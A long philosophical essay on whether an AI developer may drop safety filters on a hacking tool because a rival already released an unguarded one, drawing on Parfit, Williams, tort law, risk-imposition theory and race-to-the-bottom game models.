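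Parfit's best-known example extends this to large numbers. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand victims' machines. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

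In the two-killer case, Parfit's principle forbids Y to shoot even if he is certain that X will. If A and B each decide independently to release on the same morning, both act wrongly, and neither can use the other's release as an excuse.

A's actual situation is different, because A held back until B had released. Parfit describes a case in which X has given a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man at once and without pain, and he does so only because the man is about to die anyway. If X had not used the poison, Y would not have acted and the man would have lived. But the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, so Parfit needs some way to decide who belongs to a group that together does harm. He counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented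 the harm by all acting differently. Here that is X alone, and Parfit holds that Y did what he ought to do.

A resembles this second Y in one respect. If B had kept its filters, A would have kept its own, and the hospitals would have been safe. So B alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting differently. Taken literally, Parfit's principle implies that a firm acted wrongly if it would have released anyway, but not if it released only because its competitor had. This is a considerable argument for matching, though defenders of matching seldom make it.

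The literal reading excuses too much, however. A gunman might see that someone else's fatal bullet is already on its way to a man, and for that reason alone fire a second one into him. Under the smallest-group test he has no part in the killing, but hardly anyone would say he did nothing wrong. Parfit's Y also had a strong reason to act, since he saved a life, whereas A would mostly be protecting its sales. The test may settle who caused a death but leave open who behaved acceptably towards the victim.

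Parfit later gave up the principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he marked as very rough, he wrote of his earlier appeal to sets of acts that "the mistake was mine". He now held that when I ask what I should do, other people's acts are part of my circumstances. Two people may together produce a worse result than they could have, even if each does the best he can given what the other does. Since only individuals make decisions, each should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness on the evidence available to him. On this view, A's managers are back to Kagan's calculation, and they should treat B's release as a fact when they make it.

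Still, his retraction does not make the verdict on the two killers easier to accept. Someone who thinks both did wrong can keep the example and look for a different explanation, for instance that each aimed a gun at a man who had a right not to be shot.

### What courts do when wrongdoers blame each other

Judges have faced a version of the two killers case in claims for compensation. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, an American case from 1927, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with another and destroyed the claimant's timber. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the railway liable for the whole loss, but suggested that the result might differ if the other fire had a natural cause.

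The origin of the other fire matters, even though the timber burns either way. If two careless people start the fires and each may use the other's as a defence, the owner gets nothing because he was wronged twice, though he would have been paid in full if only one of them had been careless. The same problem arises if A may excuse its release by pointing to B's, and B may excuse its own by pointing to A's.

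The best-known English case is *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in 2002. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after working for several employers who had each negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. Doctors could not tell which employer's dust had caused the disease. Normally a claimant must show that he would probably have stayed healthy without the defendant's negligence, and no worker could show that against any particular employer. The judges held that it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk.

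In *Fairchild*, the employers argued that nobody could prove whose dust was responsible for a worker's illness. This is not quite the no-difference argument, because they did not claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. But the judges still refused to let several wrongdoers escape liability merely because there were several of them.

The courts have kept the exception narrow. They had rejected similar reasoning in *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), where a hospital's error with oxygen was only one of five different possible causes of a premature baby's blindness. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each asbestos employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that within months, but only for mesothelioma. A worker has no claim of this kind until he falls ill, so the doctrine does not settle whether the employer was entitled to expose him to the risk.

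An older English case, *Performance Cars v Abraham* (1961), is more favourable to the second wrongdoer. A driver carelessly hit a Rolls-Royce that another driver had hit two weeks earlier. The Court of Appeal held that the second driver did not have to pay for a respray, because the car already needed one after the first collision. Similarly, if B's customers have already stolen and published a hospital's patient records, a later theft of the same records with A's program might add little or nothing to the compensation due. But the ruling does not mean that drivers may carelessly hit cars that are already damaged.

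Criminal law goes further in cases of complicity, where one person helps another to do wrong. In *State v. Tally*, an Alabama case of 1894, a judge named Tally stopped a telegram that would have warned a man that killers were after him. The court held that help counts even if the killing would have happened without it. Likewise, A has helped a criminal who uses its program, even if B's would have served him equally well. But Tally wanted the killers to succeed, whereas A's managers only foresee that some customers will be criminals. The case therefore counts against the claim that a contribution must make a difference, but it does not show that A's managers are as culpable as Tally.

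### George and the weapons laboratory

In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams 1973), Bernard Williams challenges the third premise, that nothing else counts against the release. Williams imagines George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal.

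A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, would tell George to take the job and would think the answer obvious. Williams thinks that answer is wrong. In his view, the utilitarian leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, as opposed to other people's. The utilitarian instead accepts "negative responsibility", and so holds George responsible for whatever the keener man does if George lets him have the job.

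Williams connects this with integrity. Some people build their lives around certain commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. The utilitarian asks him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results overall. Williams argues that a person who agreed to this would no longer be acting on his own convictions.

Williams does not conclude from this that one may never do something terrible to prevent worse. In his second example, a captain in a South American town is about to have twenty captives shot. He tells Jim, a visiting botanist, that if Jim shoots one of them, the other nineteen will go free. The captives beg Jim to accept, and Williams supposes that accepting is probably right. But if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would, in Williams's words, be "lying, like most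 who use that phrase". A's managers should be wary of saying that B has left them no choice, because they still have the option that B has made more expensive.

A's position is weaker than Jim's. Jim can save nineteen people, and the people at risk want him to act. By assumption, A's release saves nobody from an attack, and the hospitals have not asked for it. George's case is harder than A's in one way, because his refusal would speed up the weapons research. Whether a firm's presence reduces harm, as George's would by slowing the research, is a separate argument.

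Integrity is a limited reason against matching. A company has no life built around a conviction, though its engineers may. More importantly, George has this reason because he objects to the weapons, and the keener man doesn't have it. If integrity were the only objection to an unguarded release, it would bind only the firms that already had scruples, but the own-standard principle is supposed to apply to firms with and without them. Williams's more basic claim about responsibility carries over better, since B is as answerable for its own releases as A is, whether or not either has scruples.

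A firm may also have a duty of fairness. Glover distinguishes a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, from a person who doesn't vote, which gives nobody extra work. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, raises the objection that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it burdens no one. If firms C and D bear the cost of keeping their filters, A would be taking advantage of them by dropping its own, even if no attacker noticed. This objection doesn't apply if A is the only careful firm left.

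### The charge of clean hands

A consequentialist can reply that we have focused on A's conduct and forgotten the patients. One of Parfit's other examples supports the reply. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift that will save them. A fifth person could join the four, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people on his own. If he joins, he can say that he took part in a great rescue, but ten people die needlessly. If A's filters protect no one, its engineers are like the fifth person on the platform. They could spend the three months repairing hospital networks instead, and the hospitals could have A's program now. If A insisted on the filters, patients would suffer so that its managers could feel innocent.

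Williams considers this kind of charge against Jim, whom a utilitarian might accuse of self-indulgent squeamishness if he refused to shoot. He answers that the charge is circular because it treats a person's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's deaths. The person is reluctant because he thinks the act would be wrong, and he may be right. This answer defends the refusal against the accusation of vanity, but it does not show that refusing is worth the resulting harm to other people. Williams remarks that the captives rightly have no interest in Jim's integrity. Patients at a hospital that could have repaired its network three months earlier would likewise have little interest in A's integrity.

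The consequentialist reply therefore succeeds only as an argument against spending months on filters known to be useless while people who need the program wait. It doesn't show that A should sell to everybody, because most of the benefit comes from giving the program to hospitals, and A may be able to do that without selling to criminals.

A refusal may also have good effects apart from any effect on the attacks. Glover says that if his weapons scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful research and campaign against weapons work without looking like a hypocrite, and his colleagues may think a little less well of such work. If he accepts while disapproving, he may get used to deceiving people or come to despise himself. But Glover admits that one can always construct an example in which these effects are too weak, such as an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects.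 A leading developer differs from that scientist because customers, engineers and regulators watch what it does.

A consequentialist has another reason not to give managers this excuse too readily. The notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), referring to Glover's essay, discuss the worry that people would use bad versions of the no-difference argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. One solution is to keep the argument secret from all but a few specialists. A company can hardly do that, because the managers who would have to apply the argument carefully are the same ones who are losing customers to B.

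### What A may claim, and for how long

If A really adds nothing to the harm, its managers may say that no hospital is worse off because of their release. That removes the main objection for someone who judges acts only by their expected results. A victim may also have a weaker claim on A for compensation. But the managers may not conclude that they took no part in the harm, because a criminal who uses A's program has used A's help. A critic who thinks that taking part matters can still object, and can add that B's wrongdoing is a poor excuse for A because A's wrongdoing would excuse B equally well.

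The managers' claim also depends on B's program staying on sale. Before A's release, B could have prevented all ten successful attacks by withdrawing its program, either voluntarily or under a court order. After A's release, withdrawing B's program would prevent none of them, because the attackers would switch to A's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B will have to withdraw its program at the start of the year, and that the attackers then lose access to it. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.8 × 10, or eight, if A keeps its filters, and ten if A removes them. A's release therefore adds two expected attacks.

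If B sells access to its program through its own servers, it can later cut customers off or add filters. If it did, A would be the criminals' only supplier and could no longer say that the harm would happen anyway. A's claim to add nothing is stronger if B has published the program for anyone to download and copy, because B cannot take it back from the criminals.

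## What a firm owes the people it exposes to risk

A dialysis patient depends on a hospital network that criminals could attack with A's program or with B's. She bought neither program, and nobody asked her whether A should be allowed to sell one. She is concerned less with the total number of attacks in the region than with what entitles A to put her in danger at all. She is entitled to ask that even if no attack ever reaches her hospital.

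### Why people cannot have a right against every risk

One answer is that nothing entitles a firm to put people at risk, because each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others. Smith (2024) supports this in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* with a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never learns what happened. The neighbour is unharmed, yet the man has plainly wronged him, and a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop it.

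Someone who makes toast puts the neighbour at risk, because toasters sometimes start fires. In a similar case of Thomson's, she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, kills her neighbour. She holds that she ought not to have caused his death but was permitted to turn on the stove. If every such risk needed the consent of everyone exposed, any one of them could stop a neighbour from driving a car or lighting a coal fire. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, calls the result "a society of stalemates".

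A rule that allows small risks and forbids large ones needs a line between them, and Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubts that a believer in natural rights can say where it falls. Such a believer thinks that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and so sets no minimum size for a harm that is certain. It is hard to see how the same person could justify a minimum probability for a harm that is only risked.

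Any limit on the risk to each person also gives odd results. Smith imagines that the roulette player picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one of its six chambers. The neighbour's chance of dying is then 1 in 600,000, but the game is still an outrage. In another example, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man can dump poison in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people each have a 1 in a million chance. Such a limit might favour the river, although the chance that somebody is harmed there is about 63%.

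A's program is like the river. If releasing the program gives each of ten million patients a 1 in a million chance of dying, A can truthfully tell each patient that her risk is tiny, but about ten of them will probably die.

McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, thinks a theory of rights can handle these cases. As Smith reports his view, every imposed risk infringes a right, but imposing it is permissible if the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person exposed. Smith objects that a right is worth very little if someone's wish for toast can outweigh it. He proposes to consider what is normal as well as what is probable. If a toaster burns down the house next door, we look for a special explanation, such as a fault in the wiring. If the one loaded revolver goes off, bad luck is enough of an explanation. By that standard A's release is closer to the roulette,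 because nobody would be puzzled to learn that a criminal had used an unguarded hacking program to hack a hospital.

Nozick considers three policies towards a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates those he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he exposes. The third seems the fairest, but calculating and paying millions of tiny sums would be very cumbersome. Paying only the victims is easier, but money does not compensate the dead, and A's whole value might not cover the harm from one catastrophic attack.

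He also considers whether the people who gain safety from a ban must compensate the person it restricts. He thinks an epileptic who may not drive is owed compensation, because almost everyone drives and a person who cannot is badly disadvantaged. The factory's neighbours owe nothing to a manufacturer who may not use an efficient but dangerous process. This is relevant to the complaint that careful firms bear an unfair cost. A may have a grievance against B, but the dialysis patient does not owe A compensation for the sales it loses by not endangering her.

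### Fair systems and reasonable objections

Hansson starts from the position that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and considers several rules for when that right can be overridden. If a greater total benefit were enough, a factory could poison its neighbours for the sake of distant customers. If each exposed person had to gain from each particular risk, a pedestrian could stop all traffic. He therefore looks at systems in which people accept risks from one another. Drivers let each other drive nearby, and someone may accept fumes from a factory whose products they never use because people elsewhere accept fumes from a factory whose products they do use.

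Under Hansson's final rule, others may expose a person to a risk only within a social system of risk-taking that is fair and leaves her better off. A system that benefits everyone may still be unfair, for example if one class of workers does all the dangerous jobs and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and comfort.

A might say that competition in software is such a system, because it has given the patient's hospital better and cheaper tools. Those benefits are a reason to let firms compete, but the patient would get most of them from A's program with its filters on. Removing the filters adds to her risk mainly so that A keeps its customers. Under Hansson's rule, A would have to show what she gets in return for the added risk. Hansson calls the rule a preliminary proposal, and it is hard to apply because someone has to decide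 where one system ends and what share of its benefits is fair.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek gives a different account of why a risk needs justifying even when it never turns into harm. In *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), he argues that the wrong is to a person's autonomy, an idea he develops in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017). Kenneth Simons, reviewing the book for the legal journal Jotwell, explains the idea with Oberdiek's analogy of a trap. If I set a trap on a path, I take away your safe option of walking there, whether or not you ever go that way.

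Simons doubts that losing options is what victims mind. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it may cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever she does. None of her choices has become more dangerous than the others, but she has a serious complaint because she might die. Another reviewer in Jotwell objects that Oberdiek does not explain how a risk that the victim never notices reduces her autonomy. These objections seem right to me about the sponge, but a hospital that has to disconnect its machines for fear of attack has lost options in the way Oberdiek describes.

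Oberdiek then uses contractualism to judge whether A may impose the risk. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon gave the theory its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Each person compares the burden the principle would place on her with the burden the alternatives would place on someone else. Nobody may add up small gains to many people and weigh the total against one person's life. Oberdiek adds that a firm must describe the risk in its gravest form. A mine owner has to consider the danger to miners rather than the lower average danger to everyone living in coal country. Likewise, A would have to consider the danger to dialysis patients in hospitals with old computers rather than the danger to the average citizen.

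Contractualists disagree about when the patient makes her objection. If she objects before the release, she can complain only of a 1 in a million chance of death, which people accept for modest benefits. If she objects as the person who will in fact die, her complaint is as serious as any could be, but then it is hard to see how anyone could permit air travel. Simons's review in Jotwell describes a similar worry about Amish farmers, who have no use for cars. Oberdiek replies that they benefit from some other activities with the same level of risk, so they cannot reasonably reject the general principle. Simons suspects that this reply relies on adding up benefits across people, which Oberdiek wanted to avoid.

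Under a matching principle, a firm may drop any precaution that its least cautious serious rival omits. The patient can object that her safety would then depend on whichever firm cares least about it, and that no level of danger would be too high. A's investors can object that they may lose their money if A must keep to its own standard. But they chose to invest and can spread their money over several companies, whereas she did not choose to depend on the hospital's network. Her objection is stronger than theirs whenever A's filters protect her appreciably, but she has much less to object to if they don't protect her at all.

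### A patient whom B already endangers

B's program was on sale before A's, so the patient was already at risk. This arguably weakens her claim on A. If B has already set a trap on the path, a second trap in the same place removes no option she still had. And if contractualists compare burdens, the relevant burden is the one A adds, which may be small.

One could also argue that B's conduct leaves her claim against A unchanged. If two people owe her money and one refuses to pay, the other still owes her just as much. If one man is already pointing a revolver at someone asleep, a second man has no more right to do so than if he were the first. On McCarthy's view too, A's act infringes a right of hers whatever B has done. B's conduct can change the reasons for and against A's act, but A still needs sufficient reasons for it.

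The argument that her claim is stronger starts from the total risk she has to bear. Under British radiation rules, a contractor who works at several nuclear sites carries a passbook that records his dose, and the yearly limit applies to the total. If his previous employers have used up most of that limit, the next one must expose him less than it could have exposed a newcomer. The carelessness of others therefore reduces what a firm may do, which is the opposite of matching. Hansson's demand for a fair share supports the same conclusion, because a patient who already bears more than her share of risk has a special complaint about being exposed to more.

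This is hard on A, since B could recklessly use up the whole allowance and keep a more careful firm out of the market. That would be a good reason for a regulator to act against B, but it doesn't make the patient better able to bear a second risk.

Which argument is right depends on whether A's program adds to the risk from B's. If A's program can cause accidents of its own, the patient's claim is at least as strong as before, and stronger if B has already brought her near the limit of what anyone should have to bear. If criminals could do the same damage with B's program, her complaint about extra harm is weaker. She may still ask A why it should add any harm, and "B does it too" would explain only why the addition is small.

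### How much benefit is enough

On a cautious view, a firm should impose a serious risk only if the expected benefits far exceed the expected harm. Suppose A's managers expect $110 million of benefit and $100 million of harm. If their estimate of the harm could easily be wrong by a factor of three, they can hardly tell whether the release would do more good than harm. They also stand to profit from it, so their errors are likely to favour release.

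Google published a rule of this kind in 2018. Where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* quotes this rule and calls the threshold very vague. But a precise threshold, such as ten to one, would forbid a vaccine that saves nine lives for every death it causes. It may be better to ask people with no stake in the sales how sure they are that the benefit is real. The paper regards regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

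B's release does not necessarily increase the margin by which the benefits of A's release exceed its harms. If A discounts the harm because criminals can already use B's program, it must also discount the benefit to hospitals, which can already buy that program. The patient's hospital already has B's program, so it gains little from a similar one.

### Whether competition licenses the risk

Managers sometimes answer that business has its own ethics. Albert Carr made the classic case for this in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" (*Harvard Business Review*, 1968), which compares business to poker. A poker player who bluffs is not a liar, because everyone at the table expects bluffing, and Carr thought an executive who bluffs in a negotiation is no worse. He still considered it wrong to mark cards or break the law, but he thought that within the law the executive should play to win.

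Carr's examples go well beyond bluffing. In one, the head of a mouthwash company is accused of using a cheap alcohol that might damage customers' health. He answers that his company broke no law, is in a highly competitive industry, and has to take profit wherever the law allows. But the comparison with poker works only for people who have chosen to play. B's managers know that A will try to take their customers, but the dialysis patient has not agreed to compete and cannot withdraw.

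Joseph Heath's *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) gives a better account of why competitors may treat each other harshly. Heath argues that society tolerates the pursuit of profit because competition tends to produce lower prices and better products. A firm may therefore undercut a rival and even bankrupt it, though ordinary morality would condemn someone who set out to ruin a neighbour. Because the permission depends on these benefits, it does not allow a firm to profit from the conditions under which markets fail, such as customers' ignorance or costs that fall on people outside the sale (externalities).

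The damage from an unguarded program is largely an externality. A and its customer agree on a price, but a hospital bears the damage when the program reaches a criminal. On Heath's approach, B's lower costs are an unfair competitive advantage because B has moved part of its costs onto hospitals. A has reason to complain, but if A does the same, hospitals bear costs from both firms.

Heath's approach is open to two objections. It rests on economic efficiency, so it might permit the release if the gains to software buyers exceeded the damage to patients, which contractualists would not accept. And if only scrupulous firms observe his limits, customers may move to the others. Heath does, however, ask firms not to oppose regulation that would correct the market failure, so A could not claim that B's conduct leaves it no choice while lobbying against a rule that would stop B.

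### The plea that the firm had no choice

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in "A Plea for Excuses" (1956). Someone who justifies an act accepts that he did it and says that it was right or at least permissible, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies that he deserves full blame for it. If A's managers ask whether they may release the program, they need a justification, because an excuse would concede that they shouldn't release it.

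Duress is the excuse closest to a plea of commercial survival. English criminal law accepts it only under narrow conditions, which the House of Lords reviewed in *R v Hasan* (2005). The defendant must have acted because of a threat of death or serious injury to himself, his family or someone for whom he reasonably felt responsible. He must have had no reasonable way to escape the threat, and a person of reasonable firmness would have given in too. He loses the defence if he chose to associate with criminals when he should have foreseen such pressure. Under *R v Howe* (1987), duress is no defence to murder.

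A's plea meets almost none of these conditions. A company's closure is not equivalent to a person's death, and its staff can usually find other work. B has only offered A's customers another product, which is not a threat. A may be able to sell only to hospitals, raise more money or accept a smaller market. Its founders chose to enter an industry where they could foresee this pressure.

Moral blame is less strict than criminal law. If waiting would bankrupt A, we might judge its managers less harshly than managers who wanted a slightly larger bonus. A junior engineer who would lose her visa if she refused to remove the filters has a better excuse than either. But the patient faces the same danger whatever the excuse, and she may still demand that they stop.

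### The tugs without radios

A's managers might defend themselves by saying that nobody in their industry waits for filters. The best-known judicial answer to this defense comes from *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale off the coast of New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, and the tugs could have sheltered in the Delaware Breakwater, but neither had a working receiver.

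In 1932 a federal appeals court in New York held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but never sets the standard, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are so imperative that a firm must take them even if everyone else neglects them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decision to the low cost of a radio compared with the value of the lost cargo.

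Hand found no settled custom among tug owners, although Kierans and colleagues describe going without a radio as common practice. Some owners had fitted radios and others had not, and he concluded that those with radios were right and the others too slack. He therefore did not need his broader statement to decide the case, but it has become the usual American position that custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the matter.

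Medicine is the main exception. American courts have traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, reasoning that juries know too little to second-guess them. AI developers might claim the same deference, since few jurors can evaluate a filter. But doctors train for years under common professional standards and owe loyalty to the patients they treat, while an AI company has no comparable relationship with a patient in a hospital that has never bought its product.

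### Whether lost sales count as a burden

Hand later put his reasoning into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if he omits a precaution when

burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Competition enters this formula if A counts profit lost to competitors as part of the burden. Suppose the filters need $1 million of engineers' time and would prevent two successful attacks, each costing a hospital $10 million. The expected loss without the filters is then $20 million. During the three months' delay, A would lose $30 million of profit to B. If that lost profit counts, the burden is $31 million, which exceeds the expected loss, so A may leave the filters out.

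But if B earns $27 million more because A waits, most of A's loss goes to B, and the firms together lose only $3 million. Adding the engineers' time brings the burden to $4 million. At that burden, the filters are well worth having. The burden in *Carroll Towing* was keeping a man on a barge during working hours, so Hand did not have to decide whether profits that move to a competitor count toward the burden.

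There is a good reason not to count the sales a firm would lose to less careful competitors. If the tug owners could have counted the customers they would lose to cheaper tugs without radios, each could have used the others' neglect as a defence, and fiercer competition would have reduced the care they all owed. Harm to other people should count, such as hospitals left undefended because of the delay, but A would have to prove that harm separately and could not infer it from its falling sales.

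Competitors also affect the other side of the inequality, the expected loss that a precaution would prevent. If every attacker can do the same damage with B's program, A's filters prevent little loss, and the formula may not require them. A patient who relies on Hand's formula alone therefore has to show that the filters would help.

### Negligence and the AI industry

Kierans and colleagues apply *The T.J. Hooper* to AI developers. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight because American courts ask what is reasonable and not only what is usual. A developer that ignored the framework could not defend itself merely by showing that others ignored it too. They also point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own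 security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to keep a similar responsibility for misuse. If adopted, this proposal would stop A from shifting all the blame to the criminal.

Courts have begun to hear negligence claims about AI products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued the company that made the chatbot he had been using. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her negligence and product liability claims go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no ruling on how much care a chatbot company owes or whether its competitors' practices affect that duty.

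The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They allege that the company cut short its safety testing in 2024 to release a model before Google did. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents cite the race with Google as evidence that OpenAI was careless, whereas A's managers would cite the race with B in their defence.

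Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a careful firm can also help show what the rest of its industry should be doing. As long as A keeps its filters, a patient who sues B can point to them as evidence that a competitor found them possible and necessary. If A removes them to match B, patients lose that evidence against both firms.

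## What happens when every firm follows the least cautious

A has so far treated B's release as a given. Firm C, which also has a finished program and impatient customers, will treat A's release the same way. If A may lower its precautions because B did, then C may lower its own because A did, and so on through the whole industry.

Suppose five firms each score 10 out of 10 on their safeguards, and then one of them, firm B, drops to 4. If the other four match their least cautious serious rival, all five will soon be at 4. GovAI warns of such a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company in effect sets the baseline for everyone and a single "defector" can quickly bring the rest down. This can happen within weeks, unlike the slow build-up of small increases in risk. It can also start by accident, for example if a software fault switches off B's filters and the other firms think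 B did it deliberately.

One firm can lower the whole industry's precautions by itself, but all five have to move together to restore them. The careful version of matching is meant to make A raise its precautions again if B does. But if B alone returns to 10, A's least cautious rivals are now C, D and E, who are still at 4, so A may stay there too. C, D and E may stay at 4 for the same reason.

In most dangerous industries, a legal minimum limits how far firms can cut their precautions. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. Without such a minimum, the outcome depends on what each firm gains by cutting its precautions, and two simple games lead to different outcomes.

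### Two games

In each game, A and B choose between caution and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A, and B's numbers are the same with the roles swapped.

| What the firms do | A's payoff in the first game | A's payoff in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 3 | 4 |
| A races and B is cautious | 4 | 3 |
| A is cautious and B races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

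The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is cautious, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being cautious. A gets one more point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each. If both were cautious, they would get 3 each.

Game theorists call the second game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If B races, A still does better by racing. But if B is cautious, A does better by being cautious too, since it gets 4 instead of 3. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both firms are cautious and one where both race. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the chance that B is cautious, A can expect 4*p* from caution and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so caution is better whenever *p* is above one half.

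Writers on AI disagree about which game describes a race between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so any state that pauses alone loses security. But the formula omits the damage an unsafe system would do to the state that built it, so a pause could never be worthwhile. RAND, an American research organisation, weighs such dangers against the advantage of moving first, and its model still suggests that incentives favour acceleration. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) holds that the dangers of superintelligence make the race a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing in part that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

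### Evidence about which game a firm is in

The two games differ only in what happens when the rival is cautious, so to tell which one A and B are in, we need to know what a firm gains by racing past a careful competitor. That depends on how much a lead is worth and how much of the resulting harm falls on the racing firm. If customers rarely switch supplier and hospitals bear the harm from attacks, A and B are probably in the first game. If one accident would bankrupt the firm responsible or close down the industry, they may be in the second. The same two firms can be in the first game for hacking tools and in the second for a program that might escape human control.

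Executives' statements about a joint pause are weaker evidence than they seem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. But firms in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint caution to joint racing, so one of them could honestly give the same answer and then race once the others had stopped.

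Amodei went on to say that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Firms in the second game will be careful without being forced if they know that their rivals are being careful. Either Amodei thinks that somebody would cheat even if the others kept their word, or he doubts that he could find out whether they had. Better evidence would come from what rivals did when one developer postponed a release. They used the time either for more testing or to get ahead, and a record of many such episodes would begin to show which game the firms are playing.

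The case for matching is stronger in the first game. Once B races, A loses a point by staying cautious, and A's caution won't change B's choice, because B scores higher by racing whatever A does. If the firms will face the same choice many times, matching can also work as a threat. Suppose B knows that if it races once, A will race in every later round. B then gets 3 points in every round if it stays cautious, or 4 points once and 1 in each later round if it races. Racing gains B one point now but loses it two in each later round, so B does at least as well by staying cautious, provided it values each round at least a third as much as the one before.

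This may be the best argument for matching, but it supports announcing the policy before B decides. If B has already released its program, the threat has failed. Carrying it out might make A's next threat more believable, but it would also expose hospital patients to risk when they had no part in the firms' dispute. Both games include only the firms' payoffs and leave out the patients' losses.

In the second game, matching can cause the race that A fears. If A drops its filters on a rumour that B is about to do so, B's best reply is to drop its own, and each firm's payoff falls from 4 to 1. A would do better to act cautiously first and let B see it, because B's best reply would then be to act cautiously too.

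### *Racing to the precipice*

Real firms choose among many levels of precaution and rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for both in its model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance fixes somewhere between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
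3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down. If *µ* is large, skill decides most races, and if it is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference at this point.
5. A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0 and another team's success as 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

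The model then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The two balance when

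*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap *∆* between the two most capable teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety below *s* − *∆*. It would then get at most *s* − *∆*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) for letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *∆*/*e* before the second team gains by competing.

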